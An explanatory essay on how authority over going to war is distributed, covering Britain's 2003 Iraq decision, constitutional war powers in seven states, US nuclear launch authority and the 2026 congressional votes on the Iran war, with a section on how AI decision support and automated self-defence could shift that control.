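# Who controls the decision to go to war, and how AI could change it

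## What does it mean to control a decision to go to war?

The resort to force is a state's decision to begin or join armed conflict. The United Nations Charter limits this decision, while international humanitarian law governs the conduct of war, which is how the state then fights. In any state, a few people hold the legal right to order a war, but many others can help or hinder them, including intelligence officers, ministers, legislators, taxpayers, soldiers and allied governments. The number of these people a leader needs varies from one state to another, and it can fall when a technology allows the leader to do without some of them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce or increase that number.

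### Authority, control and influence

Formal authority is the legal right to order or approve a war. Effective control is the practical ability to make a war happen or prevent it, with or without that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew much the same distinction for firms and governments in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), and modeled how one party can hold formal authority while another has effective control.

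In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who learns the facts picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and their interests overlap enough that his preferred project would do her some good. His proposal therefore goes through with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a leader masters the facts in one case out of five, and her staff in nine out of ten. She keeps the full right to decide, yet she approves whatever the staff proposes in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and an international crisis brings both. A leader has less reason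 to accept her staff's proposals if she thinks their aims are far from her own.

Influence is weaker than control. A person has influence when their arguments change what the decision maker believes or wants, but the decision maker can still ignore them. If someone says no and the war goes ahead anyway, that person had influence at most.

A person or body that passes the test is a veto player. The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), defined veto players as individual or collective actors whose agreement is required to change the status quo. A collective actor, such as a parliament, agrees by majority vote. Some veto players get their position from a constitution, while others gain it through politics. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* gives the example of a party that joins a governing coalition. The status quo is peace before the fighting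 starts and war afterwards, so a legislature that could have prevented a war by withholding its consent may need to assemble a majority to stop it once the fighting has started.

### The stages of a war decision

A state usually arrives at war through a series of choices, and different people have a hand in each.

| Stage | What people settle | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence | What the adversary has and intends | Intelligence agencies, allied services, leaders who set the questions |
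| Setting the options | Which courses of action reach the leader | Military staffs, senior officials, close advisers |
| Authorising | Whether to use force | Head of state or government, cabinet, legislature, government lawyers |
| Paying | Where the money comes from | Finance ministry, legislature, taxpayers, lenders |
| Carrying out | Whether orders become operations | Commanders, soldiers, suppliers |
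| Continuing | Whether to commit more troops and money | Leaders, legislature, voters, allies |
| Ending | When to stop and on what terms | Leaders, legislature, allies, the adversary |

Formal authority is mostly in the authorising and paying rows, but effective control can be in any row. Officials who drop a peaceful option from the list don't need a veto to block it, and soldiers who refuse to fight can stop a war that every lawful authority has approved.

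### Two measures of concentration

Two numbers describe how concentrated control is: the size of the smallest group whose agreement is enough to start a war, and the size of the smallest group whose refusal is enough to stop one. An imaginary state, for example, might have a president, a deputy and a separate council of nine.

| Rule for going to war | Enough to start | Enough to stop |
|---|---|---|
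| The president alone decides | 1 | 1 |
| The president and a majority of the council must agree | 6 | 1 |
| The president or the deputy may order it, each acting alone | 1 | 2 |
| A majority of the council decides | 5 | 5 |
| All nine councillors must agree | 9 | 1 |

If the president needs the council's consent to go to war, the starting number rises from 1 to 6 and the stopping number stays at 1. If the deputy can instead order war separately, the starting number stays at 1, but the stopping number rises to 2 because both the president and the deputy must refuse to prevent war. In a single body of n members that needs k votes to go to war, the starting number is k and the stopping number is n − k + 1, so requiring more votes makes war harder to start and easier to block.

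The numbers don't show who is in the group. If the president decides alone, only the president can stop a war, so nobody can stop one the president wants. Under the rule that adds the council, five councillors can stop it too. The numbers can also differ between law and practice, as they did in Britain in 2003.

### Britain and Iraq, 2003

Britain's decision to join the US-led invasion of Iraq has one of the fullest public records of any decision to go to war. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), an official committee under Sir John Chilcot, questioned the ministers and officials involved and published many of their papers. Formally, the cabinet decided on 17 March 2003 to join the invasion unless Saddam Hussein gave way, and the House of Commons voted in favour the next day by 412 to 149. US forces crossed into Iraq on 20 March. But Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, pointed out that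 choices over the previous 18 months had shaped the cabinet's decision.

Some of those choices concerned intelligence. Policy officials and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret information for ministers, shared an ingrained belief that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons capabilities. According to the Inquiry, neither group examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons. Their assessments carried great weight, but ministers could still disagree with them. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who was still in the cabinet, drew a different conclusion from the same information and resigned on 17 March.

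Before the Iraq war, a small group in the British government set the options. Most decisions were made in meetings between the prime minister, Tony Blair, and his foreign and defence secretaries, with a few officials and the heads of the intelligence and armed services as needed. The cabinet's committee on defence and overseas policy had last met on Iraq in March 1999. In July 2002 Blair wrote to President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". Only Blair's own officials saw the note before he sent it. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, received a copy afterwards, but the defence secretary did not. Iraq came up at 26 cabinet meetings between February 2002 and 17 March 2003, and the Iraq Inquiry found substantive discussion of the policy at five. It listed eleven points at which a group of ministers should have discussed the policy.

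Blair disagreed, and told the Inquiry that the cabinet had gone over the options repeatedly. Lord Turnbull, the cabinet secretary at the time, thought the smaller meetings had included the right people, with one possible exception. That is a reasonable defence of how Blair ran the diplomacy, but it is weaker on the military side. The cabinet held no substantive discussion of the military options before 17 March, four days after Blair had agreed the military plan.

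The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, who advises the government on law, probably came close to holding a veto. In mid-January 2003 he told Blair that military action would need a further UN Security Council resolution. On 7 March he wrote that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one, but warned that a court might disagree. The head of the armed forces and a senior government lawyer then asked him for a clear answer, and on 13 March he concluded that the "better view" was that force would be lawful. This depended on Iraq being in breach of its obligations, so his office asked Blair to confirm that it was. Blair did so the next day, without seeking considered advice on the evidence. The legal check on Blair therefore depended on his own assurance, and the cabinet as a body never received a written account of the conflicting legal arguments.

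British law left the use of force to the government, but in practice the House of Commons had a veto. Blair told Bush on 9 March that he needed a second UN resolution to win Parliament's support, and they later discussed delaying US action until the Commons had voted. The Inquiry accepted that Britain could still have stayed out if the vote had gone the other way. Defeating the motion would have taken 281 of the 561 members who voted, 132 more than opposed it. Blair's own party was a separate constraint, and Straw advised preparing a "Plan B" of not taking part in case most Labour members refused their support.

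That veto may have been weaker than it looked, because MPs depended on the government for their facts. In September 2002 ministers published a dossier to make the case for action, and Chilcot found that it stated its judgements with more certainty than the intelligence justified. The badly informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model is in a similar position, because she can reject a proposal but lacks the information that would give her a reason to.

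The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for international peace and security, but the Council's opposition did not stop the invasion of Iraq. Most of its members thought inspections could still disarm Iraq, and France announced that it would vote against a new resolution. The sponsors dropped the resolution and went to war. Lawyers disputed whether the invasion needed fresh consent from the Council, and the Inquiry took no view on whether it was legal.

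The House of Commons could keep Britain out of the Iraq war but could not prevent the war itself. The Iraq Inquiry found that the timing was "entirely driven by the US Administration". It credited Blair with influencing Bush's decision to go to the UN in autumn 2002, but he did not change the American approach on other critical decisions. Bush could not compel Britain to fight, but Blair believed that holding back would do major long-term damage to the alliance. The Inquiry doubted this, noting that opposing the war seemed to have had no lasting effect on France's and Germany's relations with the United States.

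Cost did not restrain ministers, who chose the size of the British force without any estimate of what the conflict would cost. The direct cost came to at least £9.2 billion. The government deliberated less about the later stages than about the decision to invade. Britain took charge of four southern provinces without a formal ministerial decision and kept that role for six years. Its most consistent aim throughout was to reduce its troop numbers, but its plans to do so relied on Iraqi forces that were not ready to take over. British forces left in 2009 without having met the objectives of January 2003.

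### Frontier AI, decision support and automated self-defence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text. These models can summarise documents, write computer code, answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. A student and a defence ministry can use the same model. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe how Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed in late 2024 to make their models available to US government agencies for defence and national security, through defence-industry partners. They also warn that fluent answers lead people to believe such models have a capacity for judgement, which Erskine and Miller think the models only imitate.

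Decision-support systems are software that gives decision makers assessments, predictions or recommendations. They are used in the intelligence and options stages, and a person still makes the decision. US forces used AI tools in the war on Iran to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Erskine and Miller expect similar software to also inform the choice of whether to fight at all, and they cite reports that contractors have already tested systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks. Such a system could improve a leader's own grasp of the facts, the E in Aghion and Tirole's model. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking, could also lead the leader to approve recommendations that nobody has properly examined.

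In automated self-defence, a system detects an attack and responds without a human decision at that moment. Erskine and Miller's examples are automatic responses to cyber attacks and encounters between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles that unintentionally escalate. People decide in advance what counts as an attack and which responses to allow. Authorising and carrying out the response then happen together, so a cabinet or parliament has no time to refuse. Only people who can change the settings or switch the system off in time can prevent the response.

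### Why the resort to force has had less study

Research on military AI has concentrated on the battlefield. In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller called AI's influence on the resort to force a largely neglected prospect, and their 2026 article gives several reasons for the neglect. Software that advises a cabinet is less obviously connected with killing than autonomous weapons or targeting software, and much of it is the same product that civilians use. Governments also deliberate about war in secret and are reluctant to accept limits on their freedom to decide. Erskine and Miller offer these reasons mainly to explain why regulators have missed the subject, but secrecy must hamper researchers at least as much.

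Diplomatic texts have followed the same pattern. A US-led declaration on military AI, which 51 countries signed in November 2023, discusses weapons systems and the law on the conduct of war. More recent texts are slightly broader. A summit document from Seoul in September 2024, supported by 61 states, mentions the UN Charter and lists a lower threshold for conflict as a risk. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

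A shortage of cases also limits research on the subject. Erskine and Miller call direct use of AI in decisions to start wars "imminent and inevitable", but concede that their proposal "remains speculative". They base their prediction on the spread of AI in courts, medicine and aviation, governments' fear of falling behind their rivals, and technology companies' commercial interests. These are good grounds for expecting more AI in the work that precedes a decision, where it already contributes to intelligence collection and analysis, but weaker grounds for expecting leaders to consult it on the decision itself.

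## Who may lawfully order a war or a nuclear strike?

Most constitutions specify who may declare war, but states rarely do so now. *Chaining the Dog of War* (Ginsburg, 2014) counted five declarations or acknowledgements of war worldwide since 1990, four of them in Africa. The UN Charter restricts the use of force whatever a government calls it, so declaring war now changes little in law, and it warns the enemy. In practice, the power to send troops or launch strikes matters more, and many constitutions are vague about who holds it.

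### What constitutions provide

Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used a database of 745 national constitutions written since 1789. The most common arrangement, found in 230 of them, lets the executive declare war with the legislature's approval. In 173, the legislature declares war, and in 115 the executive can declare it alone. Another 219 do not specify who declares war.

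Some of the earliest written constitutions copied the American arrangement, in which the legislature declares war, but the power soon began to shift to the executive. Newer constitutions more often let the legislature approve what the commander-in-chief has already ordered. Under the Maldives constitution of 2008, for example, the president may send forces into action but must submit the order to parliament without delay, and parliament can revoke it at any time. About 12 per cent of the constitutions have such a rule. Ginsburg found that legislatures had kept a major role when all forms of involvement were counted.

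Constitutions are poor evidence of who really decides to go to war. Among states since 1950, military dictatorships gave the legislature the power to declare war in 19 per cent of cases and presidential democracies in 17 per cent. Most parliamentary democracies did not address the subject in their constitutions. Ginsburg argues that drafters mainly copied their neighbours and their own country's earlier constitutions, and paid less attention to the threats their country faced.

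### Seven states compared

| State | Who orders | Who must approve | When | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President, as commander-in-chief | Congress, for anything that amounts to war | Beforehand | Self-defence, and operations that the executive classes as less than war |
| Britain | Prime minister and cabinet | Nobody in law; by convention the House of Commons has a debate | Usually beforehand | Emergencies and operations that depend on secrecy |
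| Germany | Federal government | Bundestag, the elected chamber | Beforehand | Rescues and urgent danger; a simpler procedure for small deployments |
| France | President and government | Parliament, for a declaration of war or a long operation | After four months, for operations abroad | Shorter operations need no vote |
| Russia | President | Federation Council, the upper house | Before forces fight abroad | Repelling an attack on Russia |
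| China | Central Military Commission | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, for a state of war | Beforehand, on paper | No clear rule for operations short of war |
| Israel | Government or security cabinet | Nobody outside the government | A parliamentary committee hears as soon as possible | Immediate self-defence |

The framers of the US Constitution deliberately split the power to go to war between the president and Congress. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) recounts how James Madison persuaded the convention to change the word to "declare", so that the president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Only one delegate argued for giving the president the whole power. In 1801, after the ruler of Tripoli declared war on the United States, President Thomas Jefferson told Congress that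 the Constitution did not let him go beyond defence without its approval, a limit few recent presidents have observed as strictly.

British ministers can order military action under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch personally and that need no vote in Parliament. After the Iraq vote of 2003, governments came to accept a convention that the Commons should debate military action first. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the House to support strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, lost by 285 votes to 272 and gave up the plan. President Barack Obama then asked Congress to authorize strikes, but it never voted because Syria agreed to dismantle its chemical weapons. *War and Constitutional Design* treats the two requests as a reason both leaders backed down, since asking a reluctant legislature made an attack politically harder. Nobody can know whether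 Obama would have gone ahead alone. The British convention has no legal force, and Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in April 2018 without a vote, as did Rishi Sunak over Yemen in January 2024. The convention seems to work best for campaigns that a government can safely announce in advance.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends forces on an armed mission abroad. Members can accept or reject the request but not amend it. A chancellor can still put pressure on them. In 2001 Gerhard Schröder attached a vote of confidence to the Afghanistan deployment, but some members of his coalition still refused their support, according to *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004. A New Dataset* (Wagner, Peters and Glahn, 2010).

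Under Article 35 of the French constitution, as amended in 2008, the government needs Parliament's approval for a military intervention only if it continues beyond four months. The government must tell Parliament about the intervention within three days of its start, and Parliament may debate it then but not vote on it. President François Hollande sent troops to Mali in January 2013, for example, and Parliament first voted on the operation in April, after more than three months of fighting.

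On paper, Russia's rule is stricter than France's. The Federation Council must approve the use of forces abroad, and it did so unanimously on 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion of Ukraine. Its resolution left the number of troops, their location and their tasks to President Vladimir Putin. The council's members depend on the president for their careers, so its power to block him exists only in law.

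China's constitution lets the National People's Congress decide questions of war and peace. When the congress is not in session, its Standing Committee can proclaim a state of war after an armed attack or to meet a treaty obligation. The Central Military Commission commands the forces. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and leads the Communist Party, which controls both the commission and the congress. In 1979, Deng Xiaoping and the party leadership decided to attack Vietnam.

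In Israel, the cabinet decides collectively whether to go to war. Under a Basic Law, which has constitutional standing, the state may start a war only by a decision of the government, and a 2018 amendment lets the smaller security cabinet decide instead. For a few months in 2018, the law also let the prime minister and defence minister make the decision together in extreme circumstances. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, then repealed that provision, though the threats Israel faced had not changed.

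### How many parliaments hold a veto

Wagner, Peters and Glahn built their dataset, ParlCon, to find out how common a veto like Germany's is. For each year from 1989 to 2004, they recorded whether parliament could block a military deployment before it began, using a sample of 49 firmly established democracies with armed forces. They counted a veto only if it covered all military operations, with at most minor exceptions. Twenty-one countries had one at some point. The share of countries with a veto was between 30 and 38 per cent in any single year, and changed mainly because countries entered or left the sample.

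Real changes were rare and mostly reduced parliaments' power. Cyprus gave its parliament a veto. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia removed their parliaments' vetoes while preparing to join NATO, by exempting missions under NATO or another international body. Wagner and colleagues could not establish whether NATO pressed for this or governments used joining as an opportunity to do it. Where a veto existed, governments nearly always respected it. The one clear breach in the dataset was Chile's dispatch of troops to Haiti in 2004.

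The Irish government may send up to 12 soldiers abroad without parliament's approval, and the Swiss government fewer than 100. In several other countries, including Australia, Poland and Spain, parliament could declare war but could not veto any other use of force. Wagner and colleagues counted these parliaments as having little control because their governments no longer fight declared wars.

Other research suggests that parliaments have gained influence. Mello and Peters (2017), in *Parlamente in der Friedens- und Sicherheitspolitik*, found that parliaments in many democracies had become more involved in security policy since the 1990s. Ostermann and Wagner (2024) collected 1,022 parliamentary votes on military missions in 21 countries between 1990 and 2019, and found that the number of votes rose during the 1990s and then fluctuated. These findings are consistent with ParlCon's, because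 governments can ask for votes that the law does not require, and more missions bring more votes. But governments can also skip votes that the law does not require, as May did.

Whether a country has a veto seems to depend more on its constitutional tradition than on its military experience. In *External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, Peters and Wagner found that countries influenced by Britain's royal prerogative are likely to lack a veto, but did not find that a failed military operation makes a country likely to have one.

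### When a US president may act alone

US courts seldom rule on who may start a war, so presidents rely on the executive branch's own reading of the law. That reading widened sharply with the Korean War. In a 1948 memorandum, the Justice Department had accepted that a president could send troops to Palestine to protect American lives and property, but warned that doing more without Congress would go well beyond precedent. In June 1950 Harry Truman ordered the navy and air force into Korea before consulting congressional leaders. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, defended the decision with a list of 85 earlier operations that presidents had ordered on their own authority. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* explains that the list came from a 1941 debate and had originally supported a more limited claim.

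The executive branch now uses a two-part test, which the Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) sets out at length. The president must be acting for an important national interest, and the "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" of the operation must fall short of war in the constitutional sense. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, thinks that normally only prolonged and substantial fighting counts as war, typically with significant and sustained risk to American personnel.

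For Libya, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel identified two national interests: stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the UN Security Council, which had authorised force. They concluded that the operation was not a war requiring Congress's approval, because Obama planned limited air strikes and no ground troops except possibly for rescues, and the risk of substantial American casualties was low. The same office had judged it lawful to send up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and about 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995.

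The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 shows how loosely the test can be applied. US forces bombed targets in Venezuela and landed troops to seize him. Ten days later the Justice Department released a redacted legal opinion arguing that the operation was not a war in the constitutional sense, according to Lawfare's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* compares that opinion with the precedents it relies on. Department lawyers had approved the Haiti operation partly because it involved no preparatory bombardment, and the Libyan one partly because no ground invasion was to follow, whereas the Venezuelan operation involved both bombardment and ground troops.

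The lawyers compared the possible loss of the whole strike force with the 40,934 American casualties they gave for Vietnam, and thought such a loss was unlikely to amount to war. They advised only that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation was lawful, whereas in earlier opinions lawyers had reached that conclusion themselves.

The United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Trump again relied on his own constitutional powers. In *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, Anderson (2026), a former State Department lawyer, expected the administration to defend the attack with the reasoning it had used for Venezuela. He argues that a test which once weighed several factors now weighs only one, the danger to American troops. The national-interest part excludes very little, because recent opinions require only that the president could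 reasonably believe the interest exists. He also argues that the test binds a president only as far as the president wants, since the executive can rewrite it. Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* calls the office's opinions "famously promiscuously permissive".

The test does place some limits on presidents. Even under the Venezuela opinion, a large ground force facing long hostilities could need Congress's approval. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* argues that the test would restrain a president far more against China or Russia, where even a limited clash could escalate and cost many American lives. The test leaves presidents freest against weak states, and an operation passes more easily if it puts fewer Americans at risk. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which sets a time limit on unauthorised hostilities, applies mainly after fighting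 has begun.

### When Congress hands over the choice

*Delegating War Powers*, a law-review article, argues that the main question is how much of its war power Congress may give to the president, and on what terms, and that the long dispute over presidents acting alone misses this. Vietnam, the Gulf War of 1991, Afghanistan and the Iraq war of 2003 all rested on an authorisation for the use of military force, a law that allows a president to fight but does not order a war. The Iraq authorisation of 2002, for example, let the president use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" against the threat from Iraq.

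Once Congress has passed such a law, the president alone can start any war the law covers. Russia's Federation Council gave Putin similar authority in 2022. According to *Delegating War Powers*, early American delegations of this kind were rare and narrow, and broad ones became normal only during the Cold War. Some lawyers think the decision to start a war is too grave for Congress to delegate at all, while others think delegation should be unusually broad in foreign affairs. The article finds that American history does not strongly support either view. Under current doctrine, a law need only give the president an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is a low bar, though several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in raising it.

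Presidents can rely on an authorisation for years after Congress passes it, and in many countries. Congress passed one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and by 2018 presidents had invoked it at least 41 times in 19 countries, according to a count cited by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint. The group also notes that the first Trump administration used the 2002 Iraq authorisation, which Congress had directed at Saddam Hussein's government, to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani more than 17 years later.

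Recent practice fits the argument less well. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) lists uses of force during 2025 in Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria, Yemen, the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, all on the president's own authority. It lists only detention at Guantanamo Bay under the 2001 authorisation. Congress repealed the 2002 authorisation in 2025, and Trump went to war with Iran in 2026 without a new one. Tighter authorisations would do little to restrain a president who believes he can use force without them.

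### A US nuclear launch order

Fewer people have to agree to a nuclear strike than to most conventional wars. The president alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons, an arrangement called sole authority. It rests on the president's position as commander-in-chief and on a 1948 National Security Council policy that reserved the decision for him. Former officials and launch officers have publicly described the procedure, but the codes and exact timings are secret.

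1. The president considers a strike, either after a warning of attack or on the president's own initiative. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase that holds the strike options and the means to communicate.
2. The president talks to senior officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The defence secretary and other advisers join if there is time. The president can cut the discussion short, and none of them has a veto.
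3. The president chooses an option. An officer at the command centre reads out a challenge code, and the president answers from a card. This proves who is speaking and nothing more.
4. The command centre sends the launch crews a short coded message with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.
5. The crews compare the message with codes in their safes and then launch. Land-based missiles can leave about five minutes after the order reaches the crews, and submarines need roughly fifteen.

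The usual defence of the president's sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Once warning systems had detected the attack and officers had assessed it, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch US land-based missiles before they could be destroyed. A first strike usually has no such deadline, yet the president can order one by the same procedure. Under the executive branch's own test, a first strike on another nuclear power would almost certainly be a war that needs Congress's approval, given the likely retaliation. But nobody in the launch procedure is responsible for checking whether Congress has approved it.

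An officer's right to refuse an order is narrow. Military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and refuse plainly criminal ones. It also presumes that orders are lawful, so an officer who refuses one risks punishment if it turns out to be lawful. Military lawyers review the standing strike plans in advance, which makes an order to carry one out harder to challenge. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal and then offer lawful options. Robert Kehler, who had held the same post, gave senators a similar answer the same month, but could not say exactly what would happen if the president insisted.

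Launch crews know far less than a general does. They can check that an order is genuine but cannot judge the reasons for it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. A single crew could not stop a launch by refusing. Five crews control each squadron of land-based missiles and any two can launch them, so four would have to refuse.

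People around a president have sometimes tried to add a check of their own. James Schlesinger, defence secretary during Richard Nixon's last days in office, later said he had told commanders to refer any unusual order from the White House to him. He had no legal power to veto a nuclear launch, but he would have had some practical control over one if the commanders had followed his instruction.

### Nuclear orders given in advance

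Sole authority is vulnerable because an enemy could kill the president or cut the president's communications. To address this, President Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials advance authority to launch nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him, as *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* recounts. If each of the seven could act alone in such an emergency, any one of eight people, counting the president, could have started a nuclear war.

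The delegation gave an enemy less reason to launch a surprise attack on Washington, but it weakened civilian control. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* gives several reasons for concern about such delegation. A commander may misread what the president would have wanted, and will usually know less about the diplomatic situation. The public may not know whom to hold responsible. Congress, and sometimes the president, may not know of every delegation in force. Presidents have nonetheless resisted limits on their power to delegate, and according to the article, faster warfare will probably increase the pressure to delegate, possibly to AI systems as well as officers.

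Other nuclear states also place the decision with very few people. In France and Russia, the president decides. Russia's defence minister and chief of the general staff also have their own communication cases, though outsiders disagree about whether either could block a launch. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un full command over nuclear weapons. China places its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, but has not said publicly whether Xi needs the other members' agreement. India and Pakistan have each assigned the decision to a council under the prime minister, so on paper more people take part. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and publishes no procedure.

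In Britain, the prime minister alone decides whether to launch a nuclear strike, and gives some orders in advance. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

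## Can a legislature stop a war that a leader has started?

Once fighting has begun, a legislature usually has to pass a measure to stop it, and the leader may be able to block or ignore that measure. The US Congress has two main ways to try to stop a war, and the war with Iran has tested both. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president may fight without congressional approval, and Congress also controls public money.

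### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress enacted the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973, after American troops had left Vietnam. Its main provisions, reproduced on the legal website Justia, are as follows.

1. **Notice.** A president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours.
2. **The 60-day limit.** The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of the report, or of the date when it was due if that came earlier. The limit does not apply if Congress has declared war, specifically authorised the operation, extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States.
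3. **Extension.** The president may take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops' safety requires it while they withdraw.
4. **Early withdrawal.** Congress can direct the president to remove the forces at any time by concurrent resolution, a measure that both houses pass and that does not go to the president for signature.

Under the 60-day limit, a war should end if Congress does nothing. Presidents have mostly avoided this by how they word their reports to Congress. Grimmett (1999), in *The War Powers Resolution*, counted 76 reports in the law's first 25 years, and only one cited the clause that starts the 60 days. That report concerned the rescue of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized in 1975, and the operation was already over. Leaving out the clause should make no difference, since the 60 days also run from the date a report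 was due, but someone has to enforce the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) describes several cases in which the president, Congress and the courts were all unwilling to enforce the law. In Libya in 2011, the Obama administration avoided the limit in a different way, by arguing that air strikes with little risk to Americans were not "hostilities".

The concurrent resolution lost much of its force in 1983, when the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*. The case concerned the legislative veto, which Congress used to let officials make decisions while keeping the right to overrule them without passing a new law. The House of Representatives had used one to cancel a decision that allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting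 it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president. The Court did not rule on the War Powers Resolution, but according to a note in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, members should read the withdrawal clause in light of *Chadha*.

Some defenders of the clause think the ruling does not cover it. They argue that Congress used the legislative veto to take back a power it had given away by law, whereas a president who goes to war alone never had Congress's permission. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat who has led many of the attempts to end the Iran war, made the same argument when he said, "The president can't veto the Constitution."

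After *Chadha*, Congress created a fast procedure for joint resolutions. A joint resolution binds the president but, like any bill, needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The Senate first used the procedure to pass a resolution in December 2018, to end American involvement in Yemen's war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Congress passed a similar measure in 2019, and President Donald Trump vetoed it. In March 2020 the House gave final approval to another, on Iran, by 227 votes to 186, according to AP's *Congress acts to limit Trump on military action in Iran*. Trump vetoed that too, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

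### The votes on the Iran war

Trump notified Congress on 2 March 2026, two days after the first strikes, so The Indian Express calculated that the 60 days ended on 1 May. Congress had not authorised the war by then. The House rejected three attempts to stop the war, and the Senate rejected seven, before support for such attempts began to grow in mid-May.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
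| 28 February | US and Israeli forces attack Iran | |
| 2 March | Trump notifies Congress | The 60 days begin |
| Early March | Both houses hold their first votes on ending the war | Both attempts fail |
| 7 April | Ceasefire | The administration says hostilities have ended |
| 1 May | The 60 days end | The administration says the ceasefire stopped the clock |
| 19 May | Senate votes to take up a measure to end the war | Passes, but the measure later fails |
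| 3 June | House votes on a concurrent resolution | Passes, 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate votes on the same resolution | Passes, 50–48 |
| 23 July | House votes on a new resolution | Passes, 214–208 |
| 23 July | Senate votes on a separate measure | Fails, 47–49 |
| 15 September | House votes on another concurrent resolution | Passes, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate votes on a resolution from the House | Fails, 49–50 |
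| 3 November | Midterm elections | Democrats win both houses |
| 19 November | Senate votes on the House's September resolution | Fails, 48–51 |

The vote of 23 June completed the 1973 law's procedure for ordering a withdrawal. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that a White House official said the resolution had "no significance" and had passed only because Republicans were absent. The absences could have decided the result, since two Republicans did not vote and the resolution would have failed on a 50–50 tie if both had opposed it.

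The official also said that hostilities had ended with the ceasefire of 7 April, so there were none to withdraw from. But the United States and Iran had traded strikes in the Persian Gulf only hours before the House vote on 3 June, according to NHPR's *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran* (2026). US forces had also begun blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. The Russian magazine Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* dates a pause in the blockade to 18 June, when the two sides agreed a memorandum on preparing a peace agreement. The White House's claim was therefore most plausible when the Senate voted five days later.

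The claim that the April ceasefire had ended hostilities did not stay plausible for long. The truce collapsed in early July, the blockade resumed on 13 July, and by 23 July US forces were carrying out nightly air strikes, as Reuters' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* reported. If the ceasefire had ended one set of hostilities, these strikes should have started another, with a new 60-day limit that ran out by late September, and Congress had not authorised that fighting either.

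### Why a majority was not enough

The June resolution was a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president, so Trump only had to disregard it, although some news reports said he would veto it. A joint resolution would have been harder to disregard, but Congress would have needed two-thirds of those voting in each house to override his veto. On the June turnout, that meant 282 votes in the House, where the resolution received 215, and 66 in the Senate, where it received 50.

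If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain a president's veto. A president who wants to continue a war can therefore block a binding order to stop it, even if the whole House and 66 senators support the order. If the president needed Congress's permission before starting the war, it would require a majority in both houses.

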